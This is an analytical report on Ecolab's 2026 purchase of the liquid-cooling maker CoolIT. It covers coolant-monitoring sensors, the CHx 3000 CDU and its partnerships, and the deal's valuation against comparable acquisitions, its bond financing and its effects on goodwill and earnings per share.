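Ecolab (2025) launched a version of 3D TRASAR for direct-to-chip liquid cooling in May 2025. ServerNews' *CoolIT и Ecolab представили 3-МВт CDU с системой мониторинга теплоносителя* (2026), a Russian-language report on the newest CDU, lists seven readings: temperature, pressure difference, flow, pH, conductivity, turbidity (cloudiness) and glycol concentration.

CoolIT could already measure the first three. Its older AHx180 had sensors for flow, pressure, temperature, humidity, coolant level and leaks, according to StorageReview's *CoolIT Systems Launches New CDUs for AI and HPC Cooling Solutions*. Ecolab adds the other four, which describe the coolant itself.

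The table sets those readings beside the limits that Yaroch and Miller give for PG25 in use. ServerNews may not have listed every sensor.

| Property | Limit | What a bad result suggests | Among the seven readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glycol | 24–29% | Dilution, and a risk of microbes | Yes |
| pH | 8.0–10.5 | Acids from glycol breakdown | Yes |
| Appearance | Clear, no particles | Corrosion, dirt or microbes | Yes, as turbidity |
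| Chloride | Under 25 parts per million | Poor-quality water | Only indirectly, through conductivity |
| Copper | Under 2 parts per million | Corroding cold plates | No |
| Iron | Under 2 parts per million | Corroding or badly prepared steel | No |
| Inhibitors | Set by the coolant's supplier | Weakening protection | No |

Conductivity rises with all dissolved salts, including some inhibitors, so 2 parts per million of copper would barely change it. The pH can also give a late warning, because the buffer holds it steady until little buffer is left. Yaroch and Miller recommend a yearly laboratory analysis of inhibitors, dissolved metals, acids and the remaining buffer. Continuous sensors don't replace this analysis, but they can show that a sample is needed sooner.

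Sensors in the CDU also measure the mixed coolant from many racks, so they can miss a single blocked cold plate or microbes that cling to pipe walls. A leak doesn't change the glycol concentration, because water and glycol escape together. The concentration falls only when someone replaces the lost coolant with water, so CoolIT's level and leak sensors are more useful for finding leaks than Ecolab's chemical sensors.

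### From a reading to a repair

*The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* (Mainali, 2026) points out that chip temperatures can look normal while a coolant loop is failing. When a filter clogs, the CDU can speed up its pumps to keep the flow steady, which keeps the chips cool but leaves the pumps with less reserve capacity. A monitoring system can catch the problem by comparing pump effort with flow and pressure over time. Mainali recommends several levels of alarm, each with a named person responsible and an agreed response.

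Ecolab sends its readings to a remote monitoring center that operates around the clock, and its staff check each site every quarter. Its product page lists monitoring and expert advice, but not automatic dosing. Caution about dosing makes sense because too much inhibitor can harm the coolant. Under Yaroch and Miller's procedure, the coolant's supplier analyzes a sample, calculates the dose from the loop's exact volume, and has someone add it while the liquid circulates. After up to 24 hours of mixing, another sample goes to the laboratory.

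This kind of service is useful, but other companies offer it too. Yaroch and Miller suggest continuous monitoring for any loop larger than 250 gallons, whoever supplies it. Climate Control News' *Predictive cooling loop* (2026) reports that Old World Industries, another coolant maker, is combining its products with a partner's real-time monitoring. The chemical company Solenis has a similar partnership with Vertiv, one of CoolIT's main competitors.

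### The platform that Ecolab launched in November 2026

Ecolab introduced a combined platform in November, as it had promised when it closed the deal in July. The platform combines CoolIT's CDUs and cold plates with 3D TRASAR and Ecolab's coolants. It is built around the CHx 3000, a CDU that can remove 3 megawatts of heat with an approach (the temperature difference between coolant and facility water) of only 3°C.

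At the same approach temperature, the CHx 3000 can cool about two and a half times as much as the CHx2000, which would cool only about 1.2 megawatts.

ServerNews reports that one unit can serve up to 18 racks of up to 190 kW each. Eighteen racks at 190 kW would produce 3.4 megawatts of heat, more than the unit's rated capacity of 3 megawatts. The unit might handle that with a slightly larger approach temperature, or if the room's air removed some of the heat. At the full 227 kW of a Vera Rubin rack, 3 megawatts is enough for 13 racks.

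Customers can't yet confirm any of these figures in use, because deliveries start in the first quarter of 2027. Climate Control News' account of the launch names no customer and gives no field results. It calls the product the first smart thermal management system for direct liquid cooling, but Ecolab's *Catalyzing Growth in the AI Era* (2026), published before the CoolIT deal, already described the company's "first smart Coolant Distribution Unit" with 3D TRASAR built in. The new machine is much more powerful, and Ecolab can now supply the cold plates as well, but the combination of a coolant distribution unit and 3D TRASAR is about a year old.

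Ecolab also promises faster deployment, more computing and lower use of water and energy, but gives no figures. Cleaner coolant could reduce the work that pumps do, but the savings would be small because the CHx 3000 uses only 75 kW, which is 2.5 percent of the heat it can remove and may be a maximum. Larger savings would have to come from elsewhere in the building, for example from warmer facility water that needs less chilling. The "near-zero water footprint" that Ecolab mentioned in July would also have to come from elsewhere, since the coolant loop is sealed and loses very little water.

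### Siemens, Alfa Laval, Dassault Systèmes and Nvidia

Climate Control News' *Partnership creates AI ecosystem* (2026) describes three partnerships that Ecolab announced around the launch. Alfa Laval, a Swedish engineering company, contributes expertise in heat exchangers, pumps and valves to the CHx 3000, whose heat exchanger largely determines how small the approach can be. This partnership is the most concrete of the three because it concerns parts of a machine that Ecolab is about to ship.

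Siemens plans to combine its power distribution, automation and software with Ecolab's cooling, so that a customer can order the two as a package. Power and cooling have to match, and designing them together could save time on site. The companies have described what they will provide, but not yet a site where they have done it.

Ecolab worked with Dassault Systèmes, a French software company, on a virtual twin, a computer model that links the coolant loop to the facility water loop. A designer enters the details of the racks and can then compare different CDUs, coolants and water temperatures. The model's outputs include an estimate of how much water a data center uses per token, the small unit of text that an AI model processes. A designer might find, for example, that warmer facility water reduces the water used by outdoor cooling equipment but leaves too little margin if a pump fails.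 Ecolab calls the twin a showcase. Its value will depend on how well its predictions match real data centers, and the companies have not published a comparison.

Nvidia's endorsement carries more weight because Nvidia designs the racks that CoolIT's equipment cools. In Ecolab's July announcement, two senior Nvidia engineers, Ali Heydari and Saket Karajgikar, said that Nvidia had worked with both companies on approving coolants, monitoring their condition and developing cooling infrastructure. They mentioned laboratories, research programs and large AI installations, and praised the two companies' expertise and responsiveness. Their statement is good evidence that Nvidia takes both companies seriously, but it appeared in a press release, included no measurements and did not compare Ecolab and CoolIT with other suppliers.

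### Selling more to the same customers

Ecolab introduced its Cooling as a Service program in November 2025 (Ecolab, 2025). The program combines a CDU, 3D TRASAR and on-site support, and it covers both the coolant loop and the facility water loop. The attraction for an operator is having one company to call if a rack overheats. With separate suppliers, the makers of the coolant, the CDU and the cold plates can blame one another.

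The name suggests that customers would pay a regular fee instead of buying the equipment. If Ecolab owned the CDUs and charged for their use, it would turn equipment sales into steady income, but it would also have to pay for the machines up front. Ecolab doesn't seem to be planning this on a large scale. Chief executive Christophe Beck told investors in March that the company's approach to capital spending would stay broadly the same, according to MarketBeat's *Ecolab Details $4.75B CoolIT Deal, Targets Q3 2026 Close*, an automated summary of the call.

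Beck also said that the 1,000-plus data centers Ecolab already serves could spend three to five times as much with it once it offers CoolIT's products. The multiple is plausible because cooling hardware costs a lot compared with water treatment, but it is a poor guide to how much new business the merger will create. Suppose a hyperscaler was already paying Ecolab $1 million a year for water treatment and CoolIT $3 million for hardware. Its spending with Ecolab would have quadrupled when the deal closed, even though neither company had sold it anything new.

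A better test would be how many of those 1,000 data centers buy CoolIT's equipment because they were already Ecolab customers, but Ecolab has not published that number. Many of them may not need it yet. Beck told investors that only about 5 percent of data centers use direct-to-chip liquid cooling. If Ecolab's customers are typical, about 50 of them use it.

Ecolab may find it easier to sell its services to CoolIT's customers than to sell CoolIT's equipment to its existing customers. CoolIT's customers all need coolant and someone to maintain it, and Ecolab has far more service staff around the world than CoolIT. However, CoolIT's *From Design to Deployment* (2025) shows that the company had a services team before the takeover, so it was already doing some of this business.

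### Will customers have to keep buying?

Ecolab makes most of its money from products that customers use up and reorder, such as detergents and water-treatment chemicals. On the March call, analysts asked whether CoolIT would make Ecolab more of an equipment company, with sales that depend on how much its customers are building. Beck answered that Ecolab's model was "90% recurring" and would remain so. He argued that new generations of chips need new cold plates and that rising power requires better CDUs.

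Beck is nearly right about the company as a whole, even if none of CoolIT's sales recur. If 90 percent of Ecolab's $16.1 billion in sales recurs, adding CoolIT's $550 million would lower the recurring share to about 87 percent. The objection matters more within Global High-Tech, where CoolIT brings in over a third of sales.

His argument is strong for cold plates, which make up about a third of CoolIT's revenue. A cold plate has to fit a particular processor and handle its heat, and CoolIT (2026) expects processors approaching 4 kW to need improved designs. Operators who replace their servers will need new plates, but they don't have to buy them from CoolIT. Unlike a supplier whose customers reorder detergent, CoolIT has to win the order again with each generation of processors.

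CDUs account for the other two-thirds, and Beck's argument is weaker for them. CoolIT brings out new models quickly, but it has marketed the old ones as ready for future chips. TechPowerUp (2024) reported that in November 2024 CoolIT was promoting the 1-megawatt CHx1000 for Nvidia's Blackwell "and future generations" of AI chips. Four months later, CoolIT said the CHx1500 would have ample performance for hotter future chips, according to AIwire (2025).

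Some large buyers want CDUs to last. In a presentation on Project Deschutes, Google's open CDU design, a Google engineer describes a machine that works with many AI systems and is designed for "current and future" high-power racks (Kabbani, 2025). Yaroch and Miller likewise want operators to reuse cooling infrastructure through several generations of hardware.

Hotter chips also don't necessarily make CDUs obsolete, because a CDU's capacity is measured in kilowatts of heat, and a hall can't produce more heat than its electricity supply allows. A hall with 30 megawatts for computing can run 250 GB200 racks or 132 Vera Rubin racks, and either set needs about ten CHx 3000s' worth of cooling. An operator that replaces every GB200 rack with a Vera Rubin rack will need more CDUs, but it will also need nearly twice as much power, and it can often add the new CDUs beside the old ones.

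Some CDUs will still need replacing early. New cold plates may require more flow or pressure than an old pump can supply, and an operator may want a CDU with a smaller approach so that it can use warmer facility water. CDUs also wear out. But most CDU sales probably depend on building new data centers and converting air-cooled ones. That demand may stay strong for years, but it would fall if construction slowed.

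Coolant, monitoring and maintenance best fit Ecolab's usual business model. Beck described CoolIT's revenue as roughly two-thirds CDUs and one-third cold plates, which leaves almost nothing from these, so Ecolab has to build most of that income itself. Equipment makers can help by requiring regular coolant tests as a condition of their warranties. But a sealed loop uses far less chemical than a cooling tower, which constantly loses water to evaporation. Yaroch and Miller also note that some suppliers already test coolant annually for free for customers with large systems.

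## Was $4.75 billion a high price?

By most measures, the price was high. Ecolab paid more per dollar of expected earnings than other recent buyers of cooling companies who published enough to compare. CoolIT would have to grow by nearly 40 percent a year until 2030 for Ecolab to earn even a fairly ordinary return. Such growth is possible, since CoolIT's sales more than doubled in 2026, but few companies sustain that rate for four years.

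Buyers usually describe a company's price as a multiple of its annual sales or earnings. A shop that costs $1 million and earns $100,000 a year sells for 10 times earnings. If the earnings never changed, the buyer would need ten years to get the money back. Buyers accept a higher multiple when they expect fast growth, because rising earnings would repay them sooner.

Ecolab gave two multiples when it announced the deal. The price was 29 times CoolIT's expected adjusted EBITDA for the next 12 months, and 24 times its expected adjusted EBITDA for 2027. The announcement left out the earnings themselves, but simple division recovers them:

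$4,750 million ÷ 29 ≈ $164 million over the next 12 months

$4,750 million ÷ 24 ≈ $198 million in 2027

The price was also 8.6 times expected sales of $550 million, and earnings of $164 million would be about 30 percent of those sales. Management quoted a 30 percent margin on its March call, according to MarketBeat, so it was probably referring to adjusted EBITDA. The profit left for Ecolab's shareholders is a good deal less than adjusted EBITDA.

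The two multiples also imply a growth forecast. Expected earnings rise by 21 percent between the middle of the first period and the middle of 2027, a little over nine months later, which is about 27 percent a year. Management put the growth of the whole market at around 30 percent, so the 24-times figure depends on the market continuing to grow at that rate, but not on CoolIT taking business from competitors.

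### What other buyers paid

Companies have bought many liquid-cooling businesses since 2024, often without disclosing the price. Trane Technologies, a maker of air conditioning, did not disclose what it agreed to pay for LiquidStack, according to Digitalisation World's *Trane Technologies to acquire LiquidStack to expand data centre cooling capabilities*. Vertiv also did not disclose the price of its purchase of a European firm that maintains cooling liquids, which Kitson (2026) reported in September in *Vertiv further explores liquid cooling with King Environmental Services acquisition*.

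Three other deals have enough detail to compare with Ecolab's. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, bought control of Motivair, which makes CDUs and cold plates (Schneider Electric, 2024). Eaton, which makes power equipment, agreed to buy Boyd Thermal from Goldman Sachs Asset Management. SLB, best known for its work in oil fields, agreed to buy the German heat-exchanger maker Kelvion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SLB to buy Kelvion in $4.1 billion deal*).

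| Deal | Announced | Price of the whole company | Expected sales | Price ÷ sales | Price ÷ expected adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric–Motivair | October 2024 | about $1.1 billion (implied) | roughly $190–280 million in 2025 (implied) | about 4–6 | – |
| Eaton–Boyd Thermal | November 2025 | $9.5 billion | $1.7 billion in 2026 | 5.6 | 22.5 (2026) |
| Ecolab–CoolIT | March 2026 | $4.75 billion | $550 million over 12 months | 8.6 | 29 (next 12 months); 24 (2027) |
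| SLB–Kelvion | August 2026 | $4.1 billion, including debt | – | – | about 11 (2026) |

Boyd Thermal is the best comparison. It has about three times CoolIT's sales, and it expected liquid cooling to make up $1.5 billion of its $1.7 billion in 2026 sales. The rest comes from aerospace and other markets.

The two multiples cover slightly different periods, though. Eaton's uses earnings centered eight months after the announcement, while Ecolab's 29 uses earnings centered six months after. If CoolIT's earnings grow steadily between Ecolab's two forecasts, its multiple on Eaton's timing would be about 28, still well above 22.5. At Eaton's multiple, CoolIT would have cost about $3.8 billion, roughly $0.9 billion less than Ecolab paid.

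Some of that premium may be reasonable. CoolIT only cools data centers, and its expected margin of 30 percent is higher than the 25 percent that Eaton's figures imply for Boyd. The higher margin explains slightly less than half of the gap between the two companies' multiples of sales. Ecolab paid the rest for faster growth or to win the sale.

The Motivair figures are rougher. Schneider paid $850 million for 75 percent of the company, which would value all of it at about $1.13 billion. Schneider described the price as a "mid-single digit multiple" of projected 2025 revenue, so the table's range of four to six is an interpretation. The $850 million also includes the value of a tax step-up, which lets a buyer deduct more from its future taxable income, so the business alone cost less. Schneider bought its stake in 2024, before the largest orders for liquid-cooled AI racks.

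CoolIT looks very expensive next to Kelvion. SLB's price for Kelvion, at 11 times earnings, implies adjusted EBITDA of about $370 million in 2026. That is more than twice what Ecolab expected from CoolIT in its first 12 months, and SLB is paying less than Ecolab's $4.75 billion. SLB announced the deal two-thirds of the way through 2026, so most of those earnings were no longer a forecast. But Kelvion sells heat exchangers to many industries, and a buyer would normally pay less for a business like that than for one that sells only to AI data centers. The comparison is more useful as a guide to what cooling equipment companies might be worth once their growth slows.

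Ecolab also took on more of the risk than some buyers do. In October, Vertiv paid $1.45 billion upfront for UtilityInnovation Group, a power-equipment business, according to AiSeek's *Vertiv completes $1.45 billion acquisition of UtilityInnovation Group* (2026). The upfront price is about 13 times the earnings Vertiv expects from the business in 2027. Vertiv will owe up to $1.15 billion more only if the business meets earnings targets over the next one to two years. Ecolab's announcement describes no such arrangement, so Ecolab bears the loss if CoolIT grows less than expected.

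### How much does CoolIT have to earn?

A multiple shows how one price compares with another, but both buyers may have overpaid. A more direct test is to calculate the yearly profit that would justify the $4.75 billion price. Ecolab expects returns "significantly above" its weighted average cost of capital, the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. In its announcement, Ecolab gave neither a figure for that cost nor a date for the returns, so the calculation below uses 8 and 10 percent as plausible targets.

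return = yearly operating profit after tax ÷ price

CoolIT must earn $380 million a year after tax to give Ecolab an 8 percent return on the purchase price, or $475 million for a 10 percent return. At a 25 percent tax rate, that requires an annual operating profit of $507 million or $633 million before tax.

The sales needed to produce that profit depend on the margin. In its closing announcement, Ecolab set a target of a 25 percent operating margin for Global High-Tech by 2030. At that margin, CoolIT would need sales of $2.03 billion for an 8 percent return and $2.53 billion for 10 percent. If the $550 million is treated as 2026 sales, CoolIT would have to grow by about 39 percent a year to reach $2.03 billion in 2030, or by about 46 percent a year to reach $2.53 billion.

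On the same assumptions, CoolIT would earn about $103 million after tax in its first year, a 2.2 percent return on the purchase price. The next table shows how quickly that return improves at different growth rates.

| Sales growth a year | Sales in 2030 | Profit after tax in 2030 | Return in 2030 | First year at 8% | First year at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.14 billion | $214 million | 4.5% | 2034 | 2035 |
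| 30% | $1.57 billion | $295 million | 6.2% | 2031 | 2032 |
| 40% | $2.11 billion | $396 million | 8.3% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 50% | $2.78 billion | $522 million | 11.0% | 2030 | 2030 |

If CoolIT only keeps pace with a market growing by 30 percent a year, it reaches 8 percent in 2031, which is slow but respectable for a takeover of a young business. Growth of 20 percent, still excellent for a manufacturer, delays that by three years. The slower case is also riskier than it appears in the table, because it assumes that CoolIT grows by 20 percent every year until 2034 with no fall in its margin.

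Ecolab's target for Global High-Tech, $4 billion in sales by 2030, leads to a similar answer. If CoolIT keeps its present share of the business's sales, a little over a third, it would sell about $1.5 billion in 2030 and return just under 6 percent. To return 8 percent, it would have to supply about half of the $4 billion.

Some of the simplifications make the deal look better, such as including no money for new factories. Chief executive Christophe Beck told investors in March that CoolIT could double its sales with its existing capacity, but reaching $2 billion in sales would require nearly quadrupling them. Each extra $100 million Ecolab invests raises the yearly profit needed for an 8 percent return by $8 million.

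Other simplifications in the calculation understate the deal's value. A company that is still growing at 30 percent in 2030 is worth much more than that year's profit suggests. The calculation also leaves out anything Ecolab earns by selling coolant and monitoring to CoolIT's customers. At 30 percent growth, CoolIT falls about $85 million short of the after-tax profit needed for an 8 percent return in 2030. Ecolab could close that gap with about $460 million of additional yearly sales at a 25 percent margin. That is about $460,000 a year for each of the roughly 1,000 data centers Ecolab served when it agreed to the deal. Beck forecast that such customers could spend three to five times as much, which might produce that much in sales. But they would probably have to buy hardware too, and CoolIT's growth rate already includes hardware sales.

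First-year sales matter as much as the growth rate. If CoolIT's were $700 million instead of $550 million, growth of 30 percent a year would be enough to return 8 percent by 2030. The price would then have been about 23 times first-year earnings, close to the multiple Eaton paid for Boyd. CoolIT may be on course for this, since it is set to more than double its pre-acquisition sales in its first year under Ecolab, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ecolab Q3 2026* (2026). Whether that would exceed the $550 million forecast depends on its sales before the acquisition.

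### Is the market big enough?

Beck told investors that direct-to-chip liquid cooling was a $5 billion market in March 2026. CoolIT's expected sales would be about 11 percent of that. If the market grew 30 percent a year, it would reach about $11 billion in 2029. To be on track for an 8 percent return, CoolIT would then need about 13 percent of the market, which looks achievable.

The research firm Dell'Oro is more cautious, expecting the direct liquid cooling market to reach $7 billion by 2029, according to Fierce Network's *HVAC giant Trane buys LiquidStack to bolster AI data center cooling portfolio*. CoolIT would need about 21 percent of that market, nearly double its present share, while much larger companies also try to gain share. Dell'Oro and Ecolab may be counting different equipment, so the real gap between their forecasts could be smaller. Forecasts in this industry have also gone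 out of date quickly, and lately they have tended to be too low. The price looks easy to justify under Ecolab's forecast but hard to justify under Dell'Oro's, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

### What analysts and investors thought

Bank of America kept its Buy rating on Ecolab's shares and saw CoolIT as an attractive addition to the company's high-tech business, according to Investing.com's *BofA reiterates Ecolab stock Buy rating on datacenter deal*. It also warned that the deal would materially reduce profit per share in the first year because of interest costs. RBC also kept its Buy rating, and Berenberg raised its rating to Buy. The three banks set target prices of $326 to $337 a share, at least a quarter above the price on the day of the announcement. Those targets are for Ecolab as a whole, so an analyst could set a high one and still think Ecolab overpaid for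 CoolIT.

Management made the fullest case for the price. Beck argued that most potential customers have yet to buy direct-to-chip liquid cooling, since adoption is still at about 5 percent. He also expected quick integration because the two companies had already done "80%" of the work. The adoption figure is the better argument, although many of the remaining data centers run ordinary servers and may never need CoolIT's equipment.

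Wolfe Research was less impressed. It kept a Peerperform rating, meaning it expected Ecolab's shares to do about as well as similar ones. Investing.com's *Wolfe Research reiterates Peerperform on Ecolab stock after CoolIT deal* reports that Wolfe cited a high valuation and doubts about the bidding process. The sale was fast, since KKR had reportedly put CoolIT on the market only that month. The same article puts Ecolab's value at 20.6 times EBITDA, so Ecolab was paying a higher multiple for CoolIT than investors were paying for Ecolab. That makes sense only if CoolIT grows much faster than Ecolab.

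Bluefield Research's *Ecolab Bets on AI + Water with US$4.75 Billion CoolIT Deal* (2026) also called 29 times earnings a high valuation and noted how much less KKR had paid for the company. CoolIT was a much smaller business when KKR bought it in 2023, so KKR's gain doesn't prove that Ecolab overpaid.

Ecolab may also have bought near the top of a cycle. A slowdown in data center construction would reduce both CoolIT's earnings and the multiple that buyers would pay for them. If CoolIT earned the $198 million forecast for 2027, but buyers by then would pay only 11 times earnings, as SLB did for Kelvion, CoolIT would be worth about $2.2 billion, less than half of what Ecolab paid. At that multiple, it would need to earn about $430 million to be worth the purchase price. Ecolab doesn't plan to sell CoolIT, so a lower market value would not cost it cash, but it might have to write down the business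 in its accounts.

### How the share price reacted

Ecolab's shares were down only 0.7 percent, at $256.90, around midday on March 20, according to Benzinga's *Ecolab Unleashes $4.75 Billion CoolIT Buy For AI Cooling* (2026). That was slightly better than the market, as the S&P 500 was down 1.04 percent. Investing.com's report on Wolfe gives a fall of more than 2.4 percent, probably measured at a different time. A fall of that size would be a mildly bad reaction even on a poor day for the market.

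A company's shares often fall slightly when it announces a large purchase. Eaton's shares fell 1.8 percent before the market opened on the day it announced the Boyd deal, according to TTNews' *Eaton to Buy Boyd Thermal for $9.5B in Data Center Play*.

Ecolab's shares had also been falling for other reasons. Investing.com's *JPMorgan upgrades Ecolab stock rating on Mideast tensions selloff* puts them at $261.13 after the announcement, down 15 percent since February 27. JPMorgan recommended the shares because of the lower price. *Ecolab: On A Strategic M&A Streak* favors the strategy behind the deal but prefers to wait for a price below $250, because the shares still cost about 30 times earnings.

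By the end of October, Ecolab's shares stood at $302.98, according to InTickers' *Ecolab Inc. (ECL) Stock Analysis*, 18 percent above the midday price on the day of the announcement. CoolIT's growth may have helped, but so did the recovery from the spring selloff and better results in Ecolab's older businesses. The share price is a poor way to judge what Ecolab paid for CoolIT, because CoolIT's expected sales are only a little over 3 percent of the group's.

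## How did Ecolab pay, and what does the deal do to its debt and earnings?

Ecolab borrowed the whole price by selling $5.0 billion of notes, a kind of bond, which cost about $251 million a year in interest. In March it expected CoolIT to earn only about $164 million of adjusted EBITDA over 12 months, so the deal lowers Ecolab's earnings per share at first. Ecolab forecast a reduction of 40 cents a share in the second half of 2026, about 5 percent of the full year's adjusted earnings per share. The purchase also raises leverage, which is net debt divided by a year's adjusted EBITDA, from about 2 to about 3. Ecolab plans to bring it back to about 2 within two years, which will probably require buying back far fewer of its own shares.

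### From the loan facility to the payment

In March, Ecolab agreed to pay cash it did not yet have. On April 10 it arranged a delayed-draw term loan, in which lenders commit to provide money and the borrower takes it only when needed. Ecolab could use the loan only to buy CoolIT and pay the related costs.

Ecolab raised the money from bond investors and never drew on the loan. On May 19 it agreed to sell four series of notes through a group of banks led by Citigroup, Barclays, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The sale closed on May 29, according to Ecolab's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator. Ecolab then canceled the loan. The notes have fixed interest rates and come due at different times over ten years.

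| Notes due in June | Amount | Interest rate | Interest a year | Early repayment if the deal failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $1.2 billion | 4.60% | $55 million | Yes |
| 2031 | $0.9 billion | 4.80% | $43 million | Yes |
| 2033 | $1.5 billion | 5.15% | $77 million | Yes |
| 2036 | $1.4 billion | 5.35% | $75 million | No |
| Total | $5.0 billion | 5.01% on average | $251 million | |

The last column refers to a clause that protected investors if the purchase did not close. Ecolab would have had to repay the notes due in 2029, 2031 and 2033 if it had abandoned the deal, the merger agreement had ended, or the purchase had not closed by September 16, 2026, a deadline the companies could have extended. It would have repaid 101 percent of the amount borrowed, plus any interest owed. On $3.6 billion of notes, the extra 1 percent would have cost Ecolab $36 million.

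Ecolab could keep the $1.4 billion from the ten-year notes whether or not the purchase closed. It could use that money to repay older debt, about $1.27 billion of which was coming due within a year. The clause stopped applying when the purchase closed on July 2, eleven weeks before the deadline.

After fees and a small discount to investors, the notes brought in about $4.95 billion, roughly $200 million more than CoolIT's price. Ecolab held the borrowed money for about five weeks. Its cash stood at $5.1 billion on June 30, up from $646 million at the end of 2025.

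While Ecolab waited to close the deal, it earned interest on the cash, which offset part of its borrowing cost. Its interest income rose from $4.6 million in the first quarter to $21.9 million in the second. Ecolab classed $6.6 million of its second-quarter interest cost as a special charge, which kept it out of adjusted EPS. Since the closing, the cost of the notes has counted against adjusted EPS.

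### What the interest costs each share

Interest reduces taxable profit, so shareholders bear only part of the $251 million. Ecolab's tax rate was about 22 percent in the first half of 2026, and it had about 282 million shares:

$251 million × (1 − 0.22) ÷ 282 million shares ≈ $0.69 a share per year

That is about 17 cents a quarter. Ecolab pays the interest in cash twice a year, on June 15 and December 15. The first payment, due on December 15, 2026, covers six and a half months and comes to about $136 million.

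Ecolab's net interest cost was $73 million in the first quarter, before it sold the notes. Another $63 million a quarter raises that by 86 percent, to about $135 million. Ecolab can afford this comfortably, since its adjusted operating income in the second quarter was $809 million, six times that amount.

When Ecolab closed the deal, it forecast that the acquisition would reduce adjusted EPS by 20 cents in each of the last two quarters of 2026, mainly because of financing costs and amortization. The 20 cents is close to the 17 cents of interest, but it also includes amortization and is apparently net of CoolIT's own profits.

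### Goodwill and amortization

After a takeover, accountants divide the price into three parts. The first is the value of the tangible assets, such as factories and inventory, minus the liabilities. The second is the value of intangible assets that they can identify separately, such as customer relationships, technology and trademarks. The rest is goodwill, which covers things like skilled staff and hoped-for growth.

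Ecolab amortizes most of the identifiable intangible assets. If it values a set of customer relationships at $100 million and expects them to last ten years, it deducts $10 million from profit each year. These deductions use no cash, because Ecolab paid for the relationships when it bought the business.

Amortization can still reflect a real cost, because a cold-plate design loses value as chips change and CoolIT has to spend money on a new one.

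Ecolab doesn't take a yearly charge for goodwill. It checks every spring whether each part of the company is still worth its value in the accounts. If one isn't, Ecolab has to write down that part's goodwill and report the write-down as a loss.

The second-quarter accounts do not break down CoolIT's purchase price. The deal closed two days after the quarter ended, and Ecolab considered even a preliminary breakdown impractical. As a rough guide, the last column below applies the proportions from Ecolab's purchase of Ovivo to CoolIT.

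| Part of the price | Ovivo | Share of Ovivo's price | CoolIT, if split the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible assets minus liabilities | −$135 million | −8% | −$0.4 billion |
| Customer relationships, technology and trademarks | $517 million | 32% | $1.5 billion |
| Goodwill | $1,214 million | 76% | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $1,596 million | 100% | $4.75 billion |

CoolIT's actual split could be quite different. It has large factories and parts inventories, so its tangible assets may well exceed its liabilities. Its technology may also have a short useful life, which would raise the yearly charge.

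Early valuations can also change. In the first half of 2026, Ecolab cut its estimate of the value of Ovivo's customer relationships by $117 million, about a quarter, and moved most of that amount to goodwill. This will slightly raise Ecolab's future profits without any improvement in Ovivo's business, because goodwill carries no yearly charge.

Goodwill of $3.6 billion would add 38 percent to the $9.4 billion Ecolab already had. Ecolab tests Ovivo's goodwill separately from that of its other high-tech operations. If it does the same for CoolIT, a fall in CoolIT's value would be more likely to cause a write-down, because gains elsewhere could not offset it.

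### Where the 20 cents could come from

In February, Ecolab expected amortization from Ovivo to reduce its 2026 earnings by about 13 cents a share. CoolIT cost about three times as much as Ovivo, so similar accounting would reduce earnings by about 39 cents a share a year, or 10 cents a quarter. But CoolIT's expected adjusted EBITDA of $164 million a year would add about 11 cents a share each quarter after tax.

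| Item | Estimated effect on a quarter's adjusted EPS |
|---|---|
| Interest on the notes | −17 cents |
| Amortization, scaled up from Ovivo | −10 cents |
| CoolIT's expected adjusted EBITDA | +11 cents |
| Total | −16 cents |

This estimate is 4 cents short of Ecolab's 20 cents. Depreciation of CoolIT's factories, which the table omits, would account for some of the difference, and faster amortization could account for the rest. Ecolab's figure seems to include CoolIT's profits already, since interest and amortization alone would come to about 27 cents by the same estimate.

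Neither figure includes the one-off costs of buying and integrating the businesses. Ecolab recorded $18.7 million of these costs in the first half of 2026, mainly for CoolIT and Ovivo. That was about 5 cents a share after tax.

### How the profit forecast changed

Ecolab began 2026 by forecasting adjusted EPS of $8.43 to $8.63, 12 to 15 percent more than in 2025. In its first-quarter results, Ecolab (2026) kept that range and said it did not include CoolIT.

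| When Ecolab gave the forecast | Adjusted EPS for 2026 | Midpoint | CoolIT included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, and again with first-quarter results | $8.43–8.63 | $8.53 | No |
| July 2, at closing | $8.03–8.23 | $8.13 | Yes |
| With second-quarter results | $8.05–8.25 | $8.15 | Yes |
| October 27, with third-quarter results | $8.10–8.20 | $8.15 | Yes |

The July 2 cut was exactly 40 cents, or 20 cents for each remaining quarter, so Ecolab had not changed its forecast for the rest of the company. It expected EPS to rise 14 to 15 percent in the second half of the year without CoolIT, but only 4 to 5 percent with it.

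Management warned in March that financing CoolIT could reduce EPS by a low-to-mid-single-digit percentage, according to MarketBeat. The 40-cent drag is within that range, at about 5 percent of the original forecast, but it covers only half a year. If the drag continued at 20 cents a quarter, it would reduce EPS by 80 cents over a full year, or more than 9 percent. It should shrink as CoolIT's profits grow.

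Ecolab (2026) raised the full-year range by 2 cents with its second-quarter results. The October change was even less significant, because only the fourth quarter remained. Ecolab forecast $2.13 to $2.23 for that quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Ecolab Narrows FY26 Adj. EPS Outlook Range* (2026). The full-year range is therefore also 10 cents wide.

Third-quarter adjusted EPS was $2.18, up about 5 percent from a year earlier. That was the midpoint of Ecolab's forecast and a cent above what analysts expected. 24/7 Wall St. estimates that CoolIT reduced EPS growth by roughly 10 percentage points. That works out to about 20 cents a share, close to what Ecolab had predicted. 24/7 Wall St. also expects a larger reduction in the fourth quarter, whereas Ecolab forecast in July that it would be the same in both quarters.

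Chief executive Christophe Beck told investors that adjusted EPS would have grown by a mid-teens percentage on a pro forma basis that includes the operating performance of CoolIT and Ovivo (Walen, 2026, *Ecolab Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Actual growth was only about 5 percent, so Beck's figure must either leave out most of the interest and amortization or count them in both years. It may be a fair guide to how the businesses are performing, but Ecolab's shareholders still bear the interest cost.

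### When will CoolIT add to profit?

Ecolab expects adjusted EPS growth to return to 12 to 15 percent a year after 2026, with CoolIT included. One reason is CoolIT's growth. Another is that in 2027 Ecolab will finish amortizing much of what it acquired with Nalco, a water-treatment company it bought in 2011. The end of that charge will raise adjusted EPS even if no part of Ecolab performs better, so an investor judging the CoolIT deal by Ecolab's 2027 growth would need to subtract this effect.

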